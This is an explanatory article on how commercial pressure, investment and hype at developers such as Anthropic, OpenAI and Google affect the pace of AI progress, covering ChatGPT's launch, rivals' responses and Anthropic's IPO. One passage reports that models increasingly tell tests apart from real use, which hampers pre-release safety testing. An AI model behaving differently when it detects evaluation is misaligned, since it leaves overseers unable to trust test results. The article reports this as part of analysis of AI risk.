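# Commercial pressure at AI developers and its effect on investment, hype and the pace of AI progress

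## How money and attention turn into more capable AI

Commercial pressure at AI developers is the influence of sales, publicity and the need for capital on companies building advanced AI. It most affects frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI think that when these companies promote their models and use them to raise money, they bring powerful systems into the world before anyone can make them safe. The worry extends to individual jobs. In *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours treats work at such a company as an important option, but warns that some roles could do substantial harm and that people should probably avoid certain ones.

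Here, "capabilities" means what AI models can do, as distinct from how safe they are. "Acceleration" means a given level of capability arriving earlier than it otherwise would have. For example, if a model that would have appeared in January 2028 appears in June 2027 because its developer had more money, the money caused seven months of acceleration. "Hype" means publicity that raises expectations of a technology, whether or not those expectations prove right, so an accurate announcement can count as hype.

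### Selling models and paying for them

Marketing staff at a frontier developer plan product launches, buy advertising, brief journalists and present test results to the public. Sales staff sign up businesses and arrange for cloud companies to resell the models. Finance executives and their teams raise money, negotiating with investors and lenders, and often with the chip makers and cloud companies that will supply the computing power.

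Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus that the US securities regulator requires before a company sells shares to the public. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company spent $33 million on advertising in 2024 and $147 million in 2025, and that it attributed the increase mainly to publicity for product launches. Sales, marketing and partnership costs totalled $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, but most of that went on fees to cloud companies that resell Claude.

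Developers need outside investors mainly because they pay for compute long before customers pay them. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), a developer must book much of it years ahead, without knowing how much its customers will use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal tally of Anthropic's contracts: $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, all payable "regardless of actual usage".

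An AI developer's revenue can catch up with its spending quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure equalled 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later, and the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports. By then Anthropic needed capital less to cover losses than to meet its future obligations. It had about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases at the end of September 2026, nearly all for compute, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026).

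The $70.7 billion falling due looks more affordable when compared with Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, than with its actual revenue over the past year. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a run rate of $68 billion, which is close to the sum due. Over the twelve months to the end of September, it booked about $35 billion, or half that sum. Developers and journalists often quote run rates, which can be double a company's revenue over the past year when it is growing this fast.

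### From a claim to a rival's response

Publicity about a claim or product could speed up AI progress by raising expectations, which bring in capital and customers. The developer spends the capital on compute and staff, which makes its models more capable. Rivals then respond by spending more or releasing sooner, which starts the sequence again at their companies.

Assessing each link requires establishing a counterfactual effect, the difference an action made compared with what would have happened without it. The size of that effect depends on whose action one examines. If a saleswoman wins a customer whom a colleague would have won the following week, her counterfactual effect is close to zero, even if her department brings in billions. Similarly, investors who cannot buy into Anthropic may put their money into OpenAI, so a successful funding round can change which developer grows without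 changing how much the industry invests.

Proving that publicity raised expectations would require surveys, forecasts or prices recorded before and after an announcement, and a way to separate the announcement's effect from the product's. These effects are hard to separate because developers advertise most when they have something new to sell. Anthropic's growth in early 2026, for example, is at least as consistent with a good product as with good advertising. Its quarterly revenue growth went from 48% at the end of 2025 to 132% in the first three months of 2026, and Digiday judged from this that its advertising had apparently worked. Anthropic listed the release of a new model, Opus 4.5, among the reasons for the growth. Most of its revenue also comes from customers who pay by the amount of work Claude does, and who can stop paying if the work is poor.

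For the step from expectations to capital, economists have a standard tool in the event study, which compares share returns around an announcement with the returns expected without it. The usual version estimates how a share normally moves with the market and subtracts that movement from what the share did on the day:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The values of *a* and *b* come from the share's behaviour in an earlier period. The method works only for listed companies, so tests on OpenAI, or on Anthropic before November 2026, have to use the shares of partners, suppliers and rivals. It also needs an announcement that contains only one piece of news. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 13% of its market value after its results for the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации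 из-за ИИ*. Its spending on AI had pushed its free cash flow below zero. But the same results showed slowing growth in its search business and, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, revenue below analysts' forecasts, so the 13% fall doesn't measure investors' reaction to AI spending alone.

That episode is at least some evidence that investors don't reward every company that spends heavily on AI. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet together lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting that quarter's results. Three weeks later investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic, above the $70 to $78 the company had aimed for, although the technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). General enthusiasm for technology shares cannot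 explain that price, but high hopes for Anthropic can, as can the fourteenfold revenue growth that buyers had read about in the prospectus.

Contracts and accounts are direct evidence of whether capital turns into compute and staff. Anthropic and its co-founders sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026), worth about $93.5 billion, and the company planned to spend the proceeds on compute, infrastructure and hiring, among other things. It had raised $141.1 billion in earlier funding by the end of June 2026, but still held about $131.7 billion of that in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted by thezvi. Customers were by then covering most of its running costs. Much of the investors' money seems to have worked as a guarantee, because a cloud company is more willing to build a data centre for a tenant with $130 billion in the bank. Developers also use some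 of the compute they pay for to serve existing customers rather than to improve their models.

Good evidence that one developer's move caused a rival's response would be internal documents, or a dated decision that changed after the move. Similar timing is weak evidence because rivals share chip suppliers, read the same research and sell to the same customers. In June 2026, around the time Anthropic filed its first confidential papers for a listing, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) presented the sum as a threat to Anthropic's lead. But Google had a second reason to build. Its cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, and a cloud business growing that fast would need data centres even if Google had no rival in AI.

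Investors' expectations also drive some of the demand from paying customers. Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic, rent it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. When Anthropic relies on investors' money to sign a contract with Google, that contract counts as customer demand at Google. Some of the cloud growth that seems to rule out hype as a cause therefore depends on those expectations, but the published accounts do not show how much.

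### How much capability money buys

Much better figures exist for the link from capital to capabilities. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times. The cost of training has grown about 3.5 times a year. The gap between the two rates comes largely from better chips. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, and 3.5 multiplied by 1.49 is 5.2. On that rough arithmetic, which mixes two periods, higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower estimate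 of cost growth, 2.4 times a year since 2016. It counts hardware, energy and staff, and finds that chips are among the largest expenses.

Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into three physical causes. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips as the year before and ran them for 1.53 times as long, and the chips were 1.41 times as fast. The increase in the number of chips, which depends most directly on a developer's budget, accounted for about 40% of the growth.

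Spending on the buildings and machines has grown just as visibly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest operators of data centres, had capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) of $257.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $496.7 billion in the same months of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked what the four companies said they would spend over the whole of 2026 and how their plans grew during the year:

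| Company | 2026 plan as of January | 2026 plan as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than the one it gave in July because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Money cannot quickly remove supply limits of this kind. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million US homes, takes around two years to build, so a developer that commissioned one in November 2026 could not train models there before late 2028. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.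 Training runs whose use of computing power grows fivefold a year must therefore take a growing share of those chips or last longer, and neither can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of recent growth to longer runs and describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much successful fundraising could speed up a developer. Compute that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months, so a developer that doubles its training budget can train a model of a given size about five months ahead of the trend, provided it can get the chips. If it gets them by outbidding a rival, the rival falls behind, and the industry as a whole may gain no time.

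More compute does not increase capability at a fixed rate. Isolating its effect would require comparing models that differ only in compute, but developers change their methods at the same time. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more compute for initial training still improved models, but that improvements came increasingly from techniques applied afterwards. Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before answering. Models without that technique gained 6 points a year. Much of that difference comes from a research idea, although developers need a lot of compute, and therefore money, to exploit it.

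### More investment, faster progress and greater risk

The belief that promoting AI products makes the world less safe depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: commercial activity raises investment, investment speeds up progress in AI capabilities, and faster progress raises risk.

Investment can rise for reasons that have little to do with publicity. The four big data-centre companies generated $498 billion of cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than they invested. Much of that cash came from advertising, shopping and software businesses older than the AI boom. But outside money is becoming more important to these companies. Alphabet has planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, which makes both more dependent on what investors believe about AI.

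Investment can also rise without speeding up AI progress much if the supply of chips and power is fixed, because the extra money then mainly raises their prices. This limit weakens over several years, since high prices give suppliers a reason to build more factories and power stations.

Faster AI progress could raise risk because new systems take time to understand. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence about risks emerges slowly while capabilities improve fast, and that safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research could make capabilities advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Companies list even unlikely dangers in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits,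 so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects, though it describes how faster progress could raise risk. But some of the money that speeds up capabilities also pays for safety researchers, who often need access to the newest models to do their work. Competition also doesn't always make developers less careful. In economists' models of technology races, its effect on safety depends on what the competitors know about one another and what they stand to lose.

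## The launch of ChatGPT and the response of rivals and investors

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, to the public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) called it a "research preview" intended to learn from users' feedback. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), a software developer and blogger, many employees, including people in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

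Most of the technology behind ChatGPT was already in use when it launched. ChatGPT belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series and was closely related to InstructGPT, an earlier model that developers could pay to use. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly by rewarding answers that human raters preferred, and researchers still dispute this method's net effect on safety. VentureBeat described ChatGPT on launch day as an "early demo". The main novelty for the public was being able to converse with such a model on a web page, without writing code or paying.

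OpenAI's executives announced that ChatGPT had reached one million users within five days. The often-quoted figure of 100 million monthly users in January 2023 is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, not a number published by OpenAI. An independent Pew Research Center poll found that 14% of American adults, or roughly 36 million people, had tried ChatGPT by March 2023.

ChatGPT attracted enormous attention with little marketing from OpenAI. Users showed one another what the chatbot could do, and journalists wrote about it. The launch is therefore evidence of how rivals and investors respond when an AI product gets that much attention, but it offers little evidence of how much difference marketing staff make.

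### Google's "code red" and Microsoft's new Bing

Google earned more than 80% of its revenue from digital advertising, much of it beside search results. A chatbot that answered questions directly would give people less reason to click on advertisements. Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022. Grant and Metz of The New York Times obtained a memo and an audio recording showing that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had overturned the plans of many groups. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products before a conference in May 2023. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Google's agenda changed over nine days.

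Pichai also invited back Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019. They reviewed the company's AI strategy and approved plans to add chatbot features to search. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023, according to a slide presentation described in a New York Times report that Deccan Herald carried. These internal records are unusually strong evidence that one AI company's launch changed another's plans.

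Microsoft's case is less clear. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in January 2023 it announced a much larger investment but did not disclose the amount. Press reports put it at $10 billion, a figure repeated in Neuron Makers' *Code Red*, an anonymous online history. Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune only of "billions". On 7 February Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that day that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

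Nadella's remark shows a competitive motive, but Microsoft's push into AI began before ChatGPT's launch. Nadella had tried OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022 and then pressed every product team to adopt AI, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times investigation from April 2023 reprinted by Communications Today. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, a month before the launch, that Microsoft and OpenAI were in advanced talks about further funding. ChatGPT's success may have made Microsoft willing to pay more or move faster, but Microsoft would probably have invested without it.

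Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event and six weeks before the public could use it. In Google's promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% on 8 February, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. Google also held a presentation in Paris that day, and investors had just seen the new Bing, so the error alone is unlikely to explain the whole loss. Investors had probably come to doubt Google's position in search. If so, the fall gave Google's managers a reason to hurry for the sake of shareholders as well as users.

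### Weaker safeguards at Google and Microsoft

Google's presentation from the weeks after the launch listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks of the new technology. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the planned demonstration of a search chatbot. For other products, the company set a lower standard, aiming to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output but not to prevent it entirely. It would also "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described a proposed "green lane" to shorten the assessment of possible harms, and reported that Meta's employees were also urging their company to approve AI products faster.

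A council of senior executives reviewed new technology at Google, and Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, told the council to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and described it to her staff in a recording that the Times reviewed. Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

In March 2023 two members of Gennai's group recommended that Google block Bard's release because they thought it wasn't ready. Two people familiar with the review said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had added risks to the document. Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees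 Say* (2023) reports that one employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar", and that another received advice on landing a plane that would have caused a crash.

In 2020, before ChatGPT, Google had judged a similar chatbot, Meena, too risky to release. Together with the slides and Gennai's recording, its later decision to release Bard is strong evidence that competition made Google more willing to release a flawed product. The different decisions do not prove that Google lowered its standards, because Bard may have been safer than Meena. The evidence about how much harm followed is much weaker. The reviewers worried mainly about falsehoods, harassment and users becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot, and Google limited access at first.

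Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email in March 2023 that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes with a lead of only weeks. Microsoft laid off the remaining members of its Ethics and Society team the same month.

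Microsoft had moved most of the team to other groups in October 2022, before ChatGPT's public release, so the race may not fully explain that layoff. Its ethicists had also objected to a planned chatbot months earlier. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. The surge of interest in ChatGPT probably strengthened the position of people like Schillace in arguments that had already begun.

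### Share prices and venture capital

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023), the best-known test of investors' reaction, is an event study of listed companies that might use generative AI. If investors thought ChatGPT would make office work cheaper, shares should have risen most at companies whose employees did work it could help with or take over.

To measure this exposure, the economists took 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations from O*NET, a US database of jobs. They had a language model judge which tasks a worker could do more effectively with ChatGPT, and used the answers to give each occupation a score. From the mix of occupations at each listed company they then calculated a score for the company. They sorted companies into five groups by exposure and compared the two extremes:

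AMH return = return of the most exposed group − return of the least exposed group

The "Artificial minus Human" (AMH) return is what an investor would earn by buying the most exposed group and betting against the least exposed. It was about 5% over the two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

In a fuller version of their paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) subtracted the effect of general market movements and found that the gap was 0.44% a day, or 4.8% over the eleven trading days. Its t-statistic, which compares an estimate with its margin of error, was 4.70, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. Adjusting for five standard influences on share returns, such as company size and profitability, reduced the gap to 0.35% a day.

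There was no significant gap just before or just after the two weeks, and the gain did not reverse in the following three months. The result also held in comparisons of companies within the same industry and when the technology sector was left out, so general enthusiasm for technology shares cannot explain it.

Interest rates are harder to rule out. On 30 November 2022, the first day of the test, US Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell signalled that rate rises would slow, and American shares jumped. The Federal Reserve raised rates again on the last day of the test. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that the occupations most exposed to AI are concentrated in industries sensitive to interest rates, such as finance, information and professional services. Comparing companies within an industry removes much of this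 problem, though a change in rates can still affect some of those companies more than others.

The objection weakens the paper's evidence on employment more. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that occupations had 8% fewer job postings after the launch for each additional standard deviation of exposure, and took this as a sign that companies were replacing labour with AI. But Iscenko and Millet found that postings for the more exposed occupations had begun to fall before ChatGPT appeared, around the time the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates sharply.

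GPT-4, the more capable model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, is a smaller problem for the share-price result because the test ended three months earlier. But rumours about GPT-4 were already circulating in November, so investors may have been pricing it in along with ChatGPT. Eisfeldt and colleagues noticed that exposed companies gained again in early March, but they could not repeat the test because people already knew that GPT-4 existed. Silicon Valley Bank had also failed four days before GPT-4's release, which unsettled the whole market. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) takes a step towards separating the launches by treating them as distinct events and adjusting US government bond yields for market volatility and the tone of the news.

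Other studies suggest that investors distinguished companies with a real stake in AI from those that only talked about it. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes work by Pietrzak, who found hardly any reaction when companies mentioned ChatGPT in regulatory filings, and by Bughin, who found significant gains only at companies that had invested heavily in AI.

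Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, which made it possible to test the effect of withdrawing it. According to the same review, Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did worse during the ban than those with less. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024) reports a 1.3% loss across the whole Italian market within three days, compared with similar European companies. That figure is less convincing, because any bad news about Italy could have caused the loss. The comparison among Italian companies avoids this weakness and supports the result from 2022.

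Together, these studies make it likely that the launch raised investors' expectations of generative AI. OpenAI had offered closely related models for months, so much of what investors learnt in December 2022 was how many people wanted to use them. The result is therefore unusually close to a measurement of attention. But it does not show that the attention brought capital to AI developers, because a company's share price may rise when its office staff become more productive, even if the company pays OpenAI nothing.

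Share prices are only rough evidence of how ChatGPT's launch affected investment. UCLA Anderson Review noted that after the launch, shares rose 150% at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, and 142% at Meta. These before-and-after comparisons include the effects of other events. Nvidia's gain partly reflects the release of GPT-4 and actual orders for chips, and Meta was recovering from a long slump.

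Private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual compilation of data on the industry. Private investment in AI as a whole fell for the second year running, as higher interest rates reduced venture funding generally. These figures suggest that investors shifted money towards generative AI rather than putting more into AI overall, though the total might have fallen further without the launch of ChatGPT. A single deal could also change the generative AI figure substantially, since an investment of $10 billion, the sum reported for Microsoft, would equal 40% of it. Some startups, too, must have begun describing themselves as generative AI companies once investors were looking for them.

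### How much sooner the race began

Several companies already had chatbots comparable to ChatGPT. Google had offered one called LaMDA to a small number of people, and Anthropic had built Claude but was holding it back. Microsoft was planning the chatbot that became part of Bing. Open competition among them was likely to start at some point even without the launch of ChatGPT, so the launch mostly affected when it started.

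Pichai said in 2025 that, without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He added that Google's system still had many problems at the time. Bard opened to the public 16 weeks after ChatGPT. If Pichai was counting from ChatGPT's launch, Google released its chatbot roughly when it would have anyway, and the pressure mainly affected how finished the product was. However, he has an interest in suggesting that Google was close behind, and he was speaking almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

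Had ChatGPT not launched, Google might have waited another year or more to release a chatbot to the public. It had kept its chatbots from general release since 2020, and it had a profitable search business to protect.

Even without ChatGPT, Microsoft would probably have released a Bing chatbot at some point in 2023, which would have threatened Google's search business in much the same way. Microsoft had started work on the new Bing well before ChatGPT's launch and released it ten weeks after. The excitement around ChatGPT may have shortened that work by some weeks or months. These dates suggest that ChatGPT brought open competition forward by a few months, though the effect could have been as long as a year if Microsoft, too, would have hesitated without evidence of public demand.

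An earlier product race does not necessarily lead to earlier capabilities. ChatGPT's success cannot explain why GPT-4 exists, because OpenAI had shown Nadella its newest model in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT may have had a larger effect on later models. Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, and Brin returned full-time. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Google's new model, Gemini, matched ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks by December 2023. Sales of AI chips also grew exceptionally fast that year. All this very likely affected the pace of progress, but GPT-4 and ordinary technical advances contributed too, and no study has estimated how many months of the change were due to ChatGPT.

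### OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

Three years after ChatGPT's launch, Google put OpenAI in a similar position. Google released Gemini 3 to strong reviews in November 2025, and on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own "code red" in a memo to employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that he wanted a "surge" to improve ChatGPT.

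ChatGPT was still used far more than Gemini. SimilarWeb, which measures web traffic, published preliminary estimates of 5.84 billion visits to ChatGPT in November and 1.35 billion to Gemini. But ChatGPT's visits had fallen from over 6 billion in October, while Gemini's had risen by 14%. Google also reported that the Gemini app's monthly users had increased from 450 million in July to 650 million. Someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking told Kahn and colleagues that Altman has compared new competitors to a pandemic that a company must fight at once.

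Altman postponed plans to put advertising into ChatGPT so that staff could work on the chatbot itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* reports that he also postponed specialised agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI had been counting on revenue from several of these projects in its aim to break even by 2030. It planned to keep to the new priorities for eight weeks.

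So competition led OpenAI to put off income in order to improve its main product and the models behind it. The decision was still commercial, because OpenAI needed a model at least as good as Google's to keep its customers and was hoping to raise another $100 billion from investors. Commercial pressure can therefore push a company to work on capabilities even when that means giving up sales. The projects that OpenAI reportedly delayed were commercial, whereas in 2022 Google had moved staff out of Trust and Safety.

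The memo had less effect on the next release than its timing suggests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 within two weeks, but Altman had said in the memo that a new reasoning model would be ready the following week. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the company had been preparing GPT-5.2 for months and that the "code red" had not directly determined its date, although the extra resources had helped. Simo was a senior executive announcing a product and had a reason to deny that it was rushed, but a company can hardly build and test a new frontier model in ten days.

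Gemini overtook its competitors only briefly before new models from OpenAI and Anthropic appeared, Cai (2026) reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. In April 2026, after Anthropic had previewed a powerful model called Claude Mythos, Brin told hundreds of Google employees that they had to move faster. Even so, by May Google claimed 900 million regular users for Gemini, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

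## Anthropic's move from holding Claude back to selling frontier models

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei had left OpenAI partly because he thought it paid too little attention to safety. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. If Anthropic had released it then, Claude might have become the chatbot that introduced the public to conversational AI.

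*Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) gives Anthropic's reasons for holding Claude back. The company did not want to speed up progress in capabilities, so it generally did not publish its capabilities research and tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. It feared that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries would release untrustworthy systems. By then it had begun to release Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

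The delay is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up publicity and investment for safety. A young company may have had other reasons to wait, such as too little computing power to serve customers, but being first would probably have made it much easier to raise money. The delay postponed the public race by at most nine months, however, because ChatGPT appeared six to nine months after Anthropic trained Claude. Some observers have guessed, without firm evidence, that OpenAI heard about Claude and released ChatGPT sooner as a result, in which case the postponement was even shorter.

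### The 2023 pitch to investors

About a month after the essay, the news site TechCrunch obtained documents Anthropic had prepared for investors. Anthropic was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion and had raised half of it from an unnamed investor, according to AIwire (2023). It hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and to enter more than a dozen industries. It planned a "frontier model", provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time. This would require spending $1 billion over 18 months, according to the TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*.

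Anthropic told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. It also claimed that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Investors who believed this had a reason to buy in quickly in 2023, while stakes in the companies that might take that lead were still cheap.

Anthropic's pitch deck is direct evidence that a developer used the prospect of a decisive lead to ask investors for money while planning to build a more capable model. Anthropic was selling, so it had every reason to make the potential returns sound large. It is harder to tell whether the claim persuaded anyone, since investors could also see how popular ChatGPT had become.

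The prediction has not come true so far. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that the leading developers were still overtaking one another every few months. Amodei replied that an advantage was gradually building up, because better coding models were starting to speed up work at the companies that made them.

### The dispute over a promise

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented its largest version, Opus, as an advance on the frontier. Some close observers of the company accused it of breaking a promise. One of them had discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in October 2022 and understood that it would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first. Critics claimed that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and employees the same impression. Around the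 time of the 2023 essay, an employee had described a similar aim of staying near the front, where safety research would be relevant, without taking the lead and making the race worse.

The essay contains no such promise. Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from accelerating the release of dangerous technology. It also warned that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier". Both statements are compatible with releasing the best model on the market.

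The investor documents' claim that nobody could catch up is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay in second place. Some readers suggest that Anthropic meant to leave new entrants behind while keeping level with OpenAI. That is possible, but the claim would be an odd way to say so.

Memories of private conversations are weak evidence of anyone's exact words, but several people remember much the same thing, and the first two generations of Claude were consistent with it. Anthropic's leaders probably gave the impression that the company would not lead. If that impression attracted employees and investors who worried about AI, the reassurance that Anthropic would not accelerate AI progress helped it grow. Critics complain that the company never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

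### Coding tools and the value of the best model

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold every year and that its annual run rate was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. By April the run rate had tripled to $30 billion because of Anthropic's coding tools, according to Axios (2026). Revenue from July to September implied a run rate of about $68 billion. If revenue grew for a full year at the pace it had since the start of 2026, it would increase roughly twentyfold. Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic was doing everything it could to grow 20 or 30 times a year instead of ten.

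Much of this money comes from Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, and from companies that pay to connect their own programs to Anthropic's models. Both kinds of customer can judge quality quickly. Programmers can test the code a model writes, and they lose time whenever it fails, so a slightly more reliable model can be worth far more than its price. Companies that have connected their software to Claude can often switch to a rival's model with modest changes. Gaining or losing a small lead in capability can therefore shift a large share of sales.

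Business customers don't switch suppliers immediately. Managers at a large company have to justify the purchase to one level of the company after another before thousands of developers can use Claude Code, and Amodei considers revenue from businesses more stable than revenue from consumers. But competitors can still lure business customers away. Axios reported that when Anthropic had a series of problems in April 2026, OpenAI courted frustrated developers who used Claude and presented itself as the more reliable supplier.

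Anthropic has to commit to buying compute before it knows its revenue, so slower growth than expected could bankrupt it. Amodei told Patel that if he expected revenue to keep growing tenfold, he might buy $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to spend more cautiously than its largest competitors because of this risk. This caution limits how fast Anthropic can train larger models, but its purpose is to keep the company solvent, and every compute contract it signs increases its need for sales.

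Coding tools may also speed up AI research. Amodei said that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write code themselves. He estimated that coding models made the company's work 15–20% faster overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. If he is right, the coding tools that earn Anthropic money also help it develop its next model sooner. Patel was sceptical, and mentioned a study in which experienced developers felt more productive when using AI but were about 20% less productive.

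Amodei answered that Anthropic could not risk deceiving itself about this. "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure," he said, adding that the company made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than its competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez presented this as an admission that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits. In the interview, Amodei was defending a product and making a narrower point, that a company under so much pressure would notice if its tools were wasting its time. Even so, he volunteered that it was incredibly hard to survive economically while keeping the company's values. He did not name any safeguard that Anthropic had given up as a result.

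### Dropping the commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, eleven days after the interview, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it requires. The original version, from September 2023, made "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place or pause development and release.

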